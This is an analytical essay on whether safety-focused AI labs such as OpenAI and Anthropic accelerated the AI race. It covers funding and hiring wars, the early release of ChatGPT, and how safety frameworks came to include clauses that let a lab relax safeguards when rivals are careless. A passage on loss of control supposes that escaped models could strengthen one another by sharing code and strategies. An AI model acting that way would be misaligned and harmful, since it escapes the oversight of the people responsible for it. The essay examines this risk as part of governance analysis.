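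A founder can correct for the unilateralist's curse as experienced bidders do at auctions. The winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the object's value, so a careful bidder offers less than her own estimate. A founder can similarly ask what she would think of her plan if she learned that everyone else in her position had rejected it. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the true value of an act and people's errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. If two people could act, each should do so only if the benefit appears to exceed 0.54, and if four could, only if it appears to exceed 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on LessWrong, stresses that people who allow for their own fallibility in this way largely escape the problem. But they need some idea of how many others considered the same step, and people who decide against founding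 an AI company seldom announce it.

The ten founders could also agree to follow a majority vote. At least six would then have to make the same mistake before any of them entered, and the chance of that is about 0.6%. Biologists did something comparable in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules at a conference the following year. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out everyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. An AI researcher who declined to raise a billion dollars for that reason would have no vote, and neither would the rest of the public, who share the danger.

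Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what we now regard as progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that their principle might have ruled out Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, relies on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so hostile to dissent that a bias in favour of acting did them good. Few people would say that AI companies face such hostility today, when investors have put billions of dollars into laboratories without a product.

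The unilateralist's curse fits AI companies imperfectly because Bostrom and colleagues assume that an act has the same value whoever performs it, while founders claim that it matters who builds AI. Suppose nine groups have decided against starting an AI company and a tenth is still considering it. If the nine stayed out because they doubt their own ability to build AI safely, the tenth learns little about itself from their decision. But if they expect any new company to speed up the race, the tenth has good reason to reconsider.

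## Did safety-minded entrants make the race safer or faster?

In theory, a careful new developer can slow its rivals down or speed them up. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave safety as a reason for entering the field, so their history is the best evidence we have of which effect is stronger.

At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei described the years since he left OpenAI as almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. That experiment could show that Anthropic behaved better than OpenAI, but showing that Anthropic made the world safer would require a comparison with a world in which nobody had founded it. The two companies also react to each other, so we can't tell how either would have behaved alone.

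We have to estimate what would have happened without the entrant from indirect evidence. Sometimes we know what a rival was planning before the entrant acted, or its leaders have explained why they changed their plans. If other developers were already moving the same way for their own reasons, the change would probably have happened anyway.

Harms and benefits should both be judged by whether they would have happened without the company. Anthropic's defenders tend to argue that powerful models would have arrived without it but safety rules would not have spread, while its critics tend to argue the reverse. Either side could be right. Companies usually have more to gain from a better model than from a stricter rule, which favours the defenders, but the record sometimes contradicts this presumption.

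### Bidding for researchers and money

The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that OpenAI's founders competed on money from the start. In November 2015, while drafting the launch announcement, Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger figure than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't.

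On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and asked Musk whether he could raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI had offered its founding researchers $175,000 each. The day after the launch, it added $100,000 to each offer and asked the researchers to promise to ignore counteroffers. By February, Brockman was comparing OpenAI's offers with one from Facebook worth $800,000 a year, mostly in stock, and with Apple's, which went up to $550,000 in cash. Musk told him to raise the offers and do whatever it took.

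DeepMind made its counteroffers in direct response to OpenAI. But Facebook, Google and Apple were already paying much more than OpenAI did, so the bidding war would have gone on without it. Some of OpenAI's recruits also came from those companies or turned down their offers, and a researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI doesn't increase the number of people building frontier AI.

A reputation for safety may enlarge the field by attracting recruits who would otherwise have stayed out of it. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, has listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic on its jobs board. Critics complained that some of these were ordinary engineering posts that would help the companies sell their products, and 80,000 Hours removed one. An engineer who took such a job out of concern about AI might otherwise have worked on safety elsewhere or in an unrelated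 field. Nobody seems to have counted how many engineers took these jobs for that reason.

Investors faced a similar choice. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who fears that AI could destroy humanity, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". But he also had doubts about Anthropic, because a new safety-focused company was still "proliferation" and might speed up development. By April 2023 he had concluded that his plan had failed. He still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious lab he knew, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be doing what it was doing.

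Tallinn has since defended the investment. He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have raised the same amount from venture capitalists, and that he can spend his returns on AI safety. He is probably right about the fundraising, since Amodei's group had led some of the most impressive work in the field and investors were already interested. If so, Tallinn did not speed Anthropic up, and for a while he displaced investors who cared less about safety. He also pressed for a safety researcher, Luke Muehlhauser, to join the board, though Muehlhauser has since left.

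The displacement didn't last. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion, more than 500 times its first round, from a group led by Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital (Anthropic, 2026). Without Anthropic, some of this money would have gone to OpenAI or Google, but probably not all of it, because investors who think they have missed one company's rise often look for another in the same field.

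### The scaling of GPT

The strongest evidence that a safety-minded entrant sped up the race comes from OpenAI's early language models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that several of the company's future founders worked out the "scaling laws" in 2019, while still at OpenAI. These laws describe how predictably a model improves with more parameters, training data and computing power. The same group then led the training of GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020.

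The journalist Karen Hao describes how this happened in her book on OpenAI. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 advanced chips, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot for one model. Amodei wanted to use all of them for GPT-3, while some colleagues argued for growing the models gradually. Amodei thought OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, to give it a lead over less careful groups and time to make the model safe. OpenAI began offering outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020.

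Google was the obvious candidate to do the same at about the same time, since its researchers had invented the transformer, the design GPT is based on. According to Hao, Jeff Dean, who led Google's research division, urged his colleagues after GPT-3 to pool their computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. DeepMind put more resources into language models after GPT-3, but Meta's leaders weren't interested. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have given a team $1 billion for such a vague project, and Chinese investors began paying for very large models only after ChatGPT showed that such models could make money.

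Amodei's own recollection supports this. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he couldn't overemphasise how unlikely the scaling hypothesis had seemed at the time. If hardly anyone else believed it, other developers were unlikely to spend a fortune testing it soon.

Altman was probably right in 2015 that AI would arrive anyway, but without OpenAI it would probably have arrived later. Computing power was getting cheaper, and Anthropic notes that the amount used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year since the mid-2010s. Some critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That may be too high, but an acceleration of a year or more seems likely.

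It is less clear how much Amodei and his colleagues are to blame for this. Alec Radford had already built the first GPT, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman all had their own reasons for wanting a much bigger one. If Amodei had refused, OpenAI would probably have carried on, perhaps more slowly. GPT-3 was also not an effect of founding Anthropic, which did not exist yet. But it is relevant to how far we should trust the founders' judgement, because their plan to use a lead for safety depended on colleagues who had other plans for the model.

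### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's best-known act of restraint was holding back the first Claude, which it had trained in the spring of 2022. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei made the decision that summer, when the company had about 50 employees and the chatbot was far more powerful than anything he had seen. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Claude followed in March 2023.

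At the Council, Amodei said that Anthropic waited because it wasn't sure of the model's safety properties and didn't want to start a race. In 2026, according to NDTV, he stressed the race and said that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in the consumer market by waiting, while the world "gained a few months". He has put the delay at roughly six months. Anthropic's dates would allow for nearly a year, but a trained model is not yet a finished product, so six months is plausible.

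However, Anthropic still set off the race despite the delay. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without the rivalry between the two companies. In the full article, carried by Inside Retail, four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told his staff to release one as quickly as possible. They released ChatGPT about two weeks later.

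So whether Anthropic delayed the race or hastened it depends on what we compare it with.

| What Anthropic does | When the public race probably starts |
|---|---|
| Releases Claude as soon as it is ready | Summer or autumn 2022 |
| Builds Claude and holds it back, as it did | 30 November 2022 |
| Never exists | About March 2023 |

The case for founding Anthropic requires comparing the second row with the third, and by that comparison the world loses three or four months. Amodei instead compares the second row with the first, which shows a gain of a few months. Anthropic's restraint was real and cost the company a lot, but it mostly undid part of the harm that building Claude would otherwise have caused.

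The date in the last row is uncertain. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* also reports that OpenAI's executives brought the chatbot forward because they feared being upstaged, but it refers to rival companies in general. It adds that they wanted feedback to help improve GPT-4. Another rival might have alarmed them even if Anthropic had not. On the other hand, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT at all because its own employees were unimpressed.

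Whatever the cause, the release changed what other developers did. Google's leaders declared a "code red" and merged their two AI laboratories, Meta committed to the race, and investors put large sums into Chinese developers. The episode illustrates a problem in the game theory of races, where a company that stops helps only if its rivals know it has stopped. Altman had heard that Anthropic had a chatbot, but he might have waited until March if he had also known that Anthropic didn't plan to release it.

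### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safeguards?

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. Under the policy, for instance, a model that could give real help with biological weapons would need stricter protections against misuse and theft. Amodei hoped the policy would start a race to the top.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in a February review of its policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic published its own.

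But governments were also pressing for safety frameworks. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to set out their policies on responsible scaling. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano was also promoting the idea to developers generally. OpenAI and Google would therefore probably have adopted some sort of framework without Anthropic's example.

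Anthropic can reply that governments got the idea for these frameworks partly from its own staff, who were promoting them in London and Washington. It also showed that a company could publish one and stay in business, which an academic could not have done. A reasonable guess is that Anthropic brought the frameworks forward by some months and considerably influenced their form. An assessment that counts the three or four months by which Anthropic may have hastened ChatGPT should also count its effect on the frameworks.

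The frameworks later became part of the law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all call for frontier developers to write and publish rules for managing catastrophic risks. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before Anthropic had released anything, so Europe would have regulated AI in any case. But Anthropic probably influenced what the rules require, because legislators find it easier to demand a document that companies already produce.

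Critics argue that the frameworks let companies write their own rules and gave legislators an excuse to ask for little more. They point out that aviation regulators certify a particular design for a particular use before anyone may fly it, and that general standards for managing AI risk existed before Anthropic wrote its own framework. They also cite Anthropic's response to SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill of 2024. Anthropic opposed letting the state penalise companies for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred, and gave the bill cautious support only after legislators had amended it.

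Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed even the softened bill, so a tougher one would probably have failed whatever Anthropic said. Early, enthusiastic support from a leading developer might have helped, but there is little sign that California or Washington was about to require advance approval of AI models, as regulators do for aircraft. Any stronger proposal the frameworks displaced probably had little chance of passing at the time.

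### Safety methods

Anthropic has also tried to help its rivals through research. It reports that some companies now use classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with biological weapons, much as Anthropic does. This may be the most useful practice rivals have adopted, because it directly reduces the risk from their models. But they had their own reasons to build such filters, since a company whose chatbot helped a terrorist would face lawsuits and perhaps ruin.

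Amodei's favourite example is interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. He said Anthropic had funded a team for four years while the work had no commercial value, and had published all of it. An ordinary company would have been less likely to do the same. But Anthropic's first funding announcement lists interpretability among the subjects its staff had studied before founding the company. Chris Olah, who leads the work, could have continued it at OpenAI, although perhaps with less money and less support from management. Critics also doubt that the research has advanced enough to make any model much safer.

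Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a harder case. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Christiano, Amodei and others published an early version in 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI. The method makes models more polite and more willing to refuse dangerous requests, but it makes them much easier to sell too. Some critics count it as acceleration disguised as safety. The same critics say that any company selling a chatbot would have trained it to behave acceptably, because customers and regulators would have insisted. If they are right, someone would probably have developed the method soon anyway, and its inventors deserve less credit and less blame.

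### Anthropic's own assessment

In February 2026, Anthropic compared the results of its scaling policy with its hopes and listed several successes besides the spread of frameworks and their use in law. It said the policy had forced its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and so to build better ones. In May 2025 it had also put its third level of protection into effect, mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting chemical or biological weapons, and had found the cost reasonable.

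Anthropic was less happy with the rest. It had expected that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

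Governments had also moved slowly, especially the US government, which had shifted its priority to competitiveness and growth. Some of the protections that Anthropic thought future models would need might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic responded by separating what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and in doing so weakened some of its earlier commitments.

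The failures are the more believable part of this assessment, since a company has little reason to invent them. They also seriously weaken the safer-alternative argument. A race to the top can get rivals to adopt measures that are easy for everyone, but Anthropic found that it could not get rivals or governments to take the demanding steps that would matter most with stronger models.

The successes require more careful interpretation. Better safeguards on Claude make Anthropic safer, but they protect people from a model that wouldn't exist without Anthropic. The review counts the companies and governments that adopted frameworks but contains little about how much safer anyone became as a result. It also doesn't address the critics' main concern, whether Anthropic's presence made its rivals go faster.

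### The case against the accelerators

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics share its fear of AI. They describe Amodei and his closest colleagues as moderate accelerationists, people who sped up AI while giving safety as the reason. They criticize the group for scaling GPT, publishing the scaling laws for any competitor to read, and founding a company that soon competed on capability. They concede that Anthropic has released its models less recklessly than OpenAI, but still consider its releases reckless.

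Anthropic competed with its rivals after 2022. In July 2023 it offered a version of Claude that could read about 75,000 words at once, far more than ChatGPT could. In 2024 it released a model that many programmers preferred, and then one that could operate a computer by itself. As early as 2023, a commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front of the pack without leading it. The commenter doubted that Claude fit that aim, and feared that the two laboratories most concerned with safety were speeding up AI by racing each other.

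Anthropic and OpenAI influenced each other. Inside Retail reports that Amodei moved researchers onto "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's success with them. When Anthropic's coding tool became popular a year later, OpenAI put more resources into its own. Two close rivals who quickly copy each other's successes will each reach the next stage sooner, although most of these products would probably have arrived within a year or so anyway, since Google and others were working on similar ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei complained of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said that Anthropic's safety work made it even harder to bear.

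Defenders have two main replies. The first is that the alternative was worse, because if nobody worried about AI had founded or joined a frontier developer, the same models would have come later from companies whose leaders did not take the danger seriously. Anthropic makes a careful version of this argument in *Claude's Constitution*, where it calls its strategy a bet that holds "if powerful AI is coming regardless". That condition was much easier to believe in 2021, when Anthropic was founded, than in 2015, when OpenAI was, partly because OpenAI had already shown how to make progress toward powerful AI. Anthropic's founders therefore had a better excuse than OpenAI's, though some of them had contributed to that progress while working at OpenAI.

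The other reply is that going faster earlier may be safer. While researchers leave large models unbuilt, chips keep getting cheaper, so a developer who finally builds one can make a sudden jump in capability. This unused capacity is known as a hardware overhang. Christiano believes the effect was real and that avoiding it was worth more than all the additional safety work that slower AI progress would have allowed. Gradual progress also gives researchers real systems to study. Critics answer that the race itself created much of the capacity, because Microsoft built data centres for OpenAI and Nvidia expanded production to meet the demand.

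This disagreement matters more than the exact dates. Suppose that each additional year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Bringing ChatGPT forward by three and a half months would then raise the risk by about 0.3 points, if everything afterwards came forward by the same amount. If Anthropic's frameworks and research lowered the risk by half a point, Anthropic would have reduced it slightly overall. On the critics' estimate, OpenAI may have brought AI forward by three years. To offset that, it would need to have lowered the risk by three points in some other way, and nothing that its rivals copied from it seems nearly that valuable.

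The figure of one point per year is invented, and the answer depends on it. If safety research makes little progress without frontier models to experiment on, an extra year of waiting is worth close to nothing, or less than nothing if the overhang is large, and both OpenAI and Anthropic look much better. If the year could produce an international agreement, or a theory of how to control such systems, it is worth far more, and a few months is a lot to give up for frameworks that would probably have spread within the year anyway.

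## How have companies written their rivals into their own safety rules?

Founders justify entering the field by comparing themselves with their rivals. Several frontier developers have since written a similar comparison into their safety frameworks, where it can justify weaker safeguards on a particular model. They reason that strict safeguards on their own model no longer prevent much harm if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. They are making the weaker excuse that their company adds little risk.

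### What the clauses allow

Williams and colleagues examined these rules in October 2025 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by then. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) took competitors' models into account, though some did so only implicitly.

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had no provision about rivals, but the company added a section on marginal risk in April 2025. It applies when another developer builds or releases a model with highly dangerous capabilities and doesn't protect it as well as OpenAI has promised to protect its own. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in the same area, but it must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of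 severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The version of Anthropic's clause in force from October 2024 until February 2026 was looser. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In return it promised to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and to press the US government to act, but it didn't promise to stay more careful than the rival.

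Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that following its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower version, which let it protect a model less strictly against theft if publicly available models with weaker security were about as capable. It also wrote that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

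Meta's definition of a dangerous model depends partly on what rival models can do. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Suppose two companies release models that could each guide a terrorist group through the same attack. The group could use one model if it didn't have the other, so neither is critical by this definition. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

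Microsoft and Amazon only imply a comparison with rivals. Both ask how much a model adds to the tools people already have, and Microsoft counts models that anyone can download among those tools.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival matters most if other companies copy the clause. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, four developers are at 8, and a fifth releases a comparable model at 3. Under OpenAI's conditions, the four could come down towards 3 but would have to stay above it, so none could set a new low for the others. The decline would stop unless another developer ignored the rule. The wording of Anthropic's 2024 clause didn't prevent a company from dropping to 2, which would have given the next one a reason to consider 1.

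None of the frameworks mentions commercial pressure as a reason for these clauses, but safeguards take time and money, and Williams and colleagues suspect that companies worry about falling behind. They also point out that caution can help a company, because a good reputation for safety may make it easier to win customers, recruit staff and survive an accident.

Few other industries would accept such reasoning. A regulator would be very unlikely to let an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art, not just as safe as the worst operator. Biologists sometimes argue that one more laboratory working on an already widely studied virus adds little risk, but they work under strict regulation, which frontier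 AI developers mostly don't face.

### Would the total risk stay the same?

A company can honestly use such a clause only after establishing that the rival's model is as dangerous as it seems, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably do any of this, and found no explanation in the frameworks of how they would try.

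Developers struggle to judge the danger even of their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model needed the company's third level of protection. It knows much less about a competitor's model, and the competitor's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that aren't comparable to Anthropic's. A company that overestimates a rival's model will wrongly think it is allowed to relax its safeguards.

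Safeguards are even harder to compare, because companies keep some secret so that attackers can't study them. An outsider who tests the finished model may miss precautions the developer took before release. Two companies can also get equally good results with quite different methods. Developers don't seem to have a rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they can hardly measure a rival's.

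These uncertainties compound. If a company had an independent 80% chance of being right about each of the rival's capabilities, the rival's safeguards and the effect on total risk, it would be right about all three only 51% of the time. Its mistakes would probably favor relaxing its safety rules, because companies tend to think well of their own precautions and poorly of their competitors', and they are under commercial pressure to relax.

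Even with perfect information, relaxing safeguards would leave the total risk unchanged only under conditions that depend on the kind of harm.

Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon and a poorly protected model is already available. Another company can relax its safeguards without adding to the danger only if the terrorist knows about that model and can easily switch to it. He may know only the most famous chatbot, or find a downloadable model too hard to run. The two models must also be no more useful together than apart, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because one model can often supply what the other lacks.

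Some accidental harms, such as bad medical advice or conversations that worsen a user's mental illness, grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. Suppose two companies each have a chatbot with 100 million users. A chatbot with weak safeguards seriously harms one user in a million each year, and one with strong safeguards harms one in ten million. If only one company has weak safeguards, the two chatbots harm 110 people a year. If the other company weakens its safeguards too, the total rises to 200. Keeping them strong would have protected 90 of its own users a year, even though its rival's were weak.

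Williams and colleagues think the argument is weakest for loss of control. Each risky model adds its own chance of escape, and several escaped models might make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code and strategies.

So the clauses fit deliberate misuse best, and even then how well they fit depends on what the attacker knows and can do. But most of them apply to whole categories of dangerous capability without distinguishing deliberate misuse from other risks.

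### How standards could slip

Williams and colleagues describe two routes to weaker standards across the industry. In the first, a single developer suddenly abandons an important safeguard, its competitors use their clauses to follow, and the least responsible company in effect sets the standard for everyone. In the second, which they call the "boiling frog" dynamic, standards weaken gradually.

The gradual route may be more dangerous because it attracts less attention. Newspapers would report it if five companies dropped their protections against biological weapons in the same month, and politicians might respond. But if each company loosened a filter slightly every few months, any one change might never be large enough to prompt a response, especially since no regulator tracks the total.

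A company that uses its clause to remove a safeguard because a competitor has none also takes a legal risk. If somebody is then harmed, the company will struggle to convince a court that nobody could have predicted the harm, because introducing the safeguard showed that it foresaw the danger.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code exempts a model from its commitment on security, meaning protection against theft and tampering, if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is reasonable, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a signatory may also point to competitors to justify weaker safety measures, such as filters for dangerous requests. That would be less reasonable, because a weaker filter on a popular chatbot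 helps people who would never have managed to run their own model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy shows how much such an exception can grow. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with government authorities.

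Anthropic's October 2024 clause was much broader. It applied if a competitor had weaker safeguards and a seriously risky model, whereas the earlier version required the rival to be a bad actor and catastrophe to be imminent. Anthropic also dropped the requirement to consult governments first, and promised to lobby the US government instead.

Few readers seem to have noticed the broader exception in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The document opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection. The exception was in a footnote, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Many people took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

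By early 2026 Anthropic's models were getting close to one of its thresholds, the ability to do the work of a junior AI researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that it was increasingly difficult to rule out a crossing. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

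Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contained the promise to pause or the threshold for junior researchers. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events, and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company would not have helped anyone by stopping training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

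This is the founding argument again, now made by an incumbent. It still assumes that rivals would go on much as before and that the company is safer than they are. Anthropic admitted that no competitor had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. It was giving up the promise because it expected to face that choice.

Anthropic also had a more practical reason for replacing its old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, defended it at length and said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause.

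According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons, and said it would maintain them whatever its competitors did. But it turned a future commitment to protect its models against theft by foreign governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. For stronger protections, it used to start from strict requirements that it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from more modest requirements and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

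This reversal matters most when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is most of the time. OpenAI's 2025 clause would then require it to keep its strict safeguards, because it can relax them only after confirming that a competitor is less careful. Anthropic's new policy would let it go ahead without the stricter safeguards, which become mandatory only once it has evidence that its competitors are careful or far behind.

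Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new version and then warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they felt less had been lost than many others did. They thought the company could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option because a company that relies on an exception has an incentive to argue that it adds little risk, even when it adds a lot.

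But that incentive survives in the new policy, which still lets Anthropic justify going ahead by comparing itself with others. Anthropic could also have kept the strict starting point and required its board and an outside reviewer to approve every exception in public. That would have preserved a pause by a leading developer as a believable sign of danger, which Williams and Freund say was also lost. Such a pause might have moved governments or rivals to act. Anthropic will not achieve the same effect by publishing a report in which it calls the risk unacceptable and then defends releasing the model.

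They also feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return. They thought if collective action was really the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new document's basic design principle was flexibility. By August he said he took such policies seriously but no longer literally. He expected the company to change a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one even if it hadn't. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had both mostly made sensible decisions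 about what to release. But he also thought they should sometimes keep a commitment even when it had come to look foolish, because otherwise there was little point in making one.

His objection is especially awkward for a company that presents itself as the safer alternative. If its safety depends on people using good judgement at the time, outsiders have to trust those people, and founders of rival companies started from the view that such people can't be trusted.

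### What Anthropic must disclose

Since April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not commit it to pausing. The firmer rules in version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, concern what the company must publish and who must approve it.

Every three to six months Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report on its models, including some that it uses only internally. It must estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and say so when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models mean that it adds little. Additional rules apply if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and wants to go ahead partly because others pose risks too. It must then publish

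- what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors';
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- the benefits of keeping its models available or making more powerful ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

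These conditions are better than the ones Anthropic attached to its 2024 clause. They require the company to show its reasoning about differential safety and to report on regulation, an option that founders tend to omit. However, they don't require any evidence for the inevitability premise. In a footnote, Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This definition assumes that those risks are unavoidable, which is a large part of what such an argument ought to prove.

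This claim is particularly hard for Anthropic to make, because some of its rivals' progress comes from Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says the August 2026 Risk Report discusses this. Other developers train their models on Claude's outputs without permission and use Claude in their own AI research. Anthropic's ideas spread to them, and its success attracts investment to the whole field. Mowshowitz adds that companies also push harder when they are behind, and sees this affecting OpenAI strongly.

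The competitor baseline is therefore partly a result of Anthropic's own work. In the earlier pathogen example, a group had a 10% chance of success with a company's new model and 9% with a competitor's, so the company appeared to add one percentage point. Suppose the competitor reached 9% only by copying the company's previous model, and would otherwise have reached 5%. The company would then have added five points compared with a world in which it didn't exist. A report like this one, which lists the ways Anthropic speeds up its rivals, helps readers make that correction, but they would also need to know how large each effect is.

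Mowshowitz welcomed the decision to cover both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, and also rated the risks from automated AI research and biological weapons as low. The additional rules apply only when Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high, so low ratings, which the company assigns itself, make it less likely that it will have to follow them. Mowshowitz thought medium would have been more accurate for misalignment, and he found several of the arguments for a low rating weaker than he had expected.

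The report also explains why Anthropic concluded that its continued development of AI at the frontier does more good than harm. Its reasons include its decision to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability; its refusal to support certain surveillance and autonomous weapons; its backing for some safety laws; and its research on how models behave. Mowshowitz gave the company some credit but remarked that it could hardly be objective. Most of these reasons show that Anthropic behaves well compared with others, but to support its conclusion they would have to outweigh the acceleration described a few pages earlier.

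SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that the company had no plans to offer it to the public, and that OpenAI was slowing the release of its own next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. An analyst told Axios that if everyone else slowed down while Anthropic continued internally, Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first. Keeping a model private protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't slow a race in which companies use their best models to build the next ones.

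### If every developer adopted Appendix A

In Appendix A of its safety policy, Anthropic makes some promises that depend on what its rivals do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

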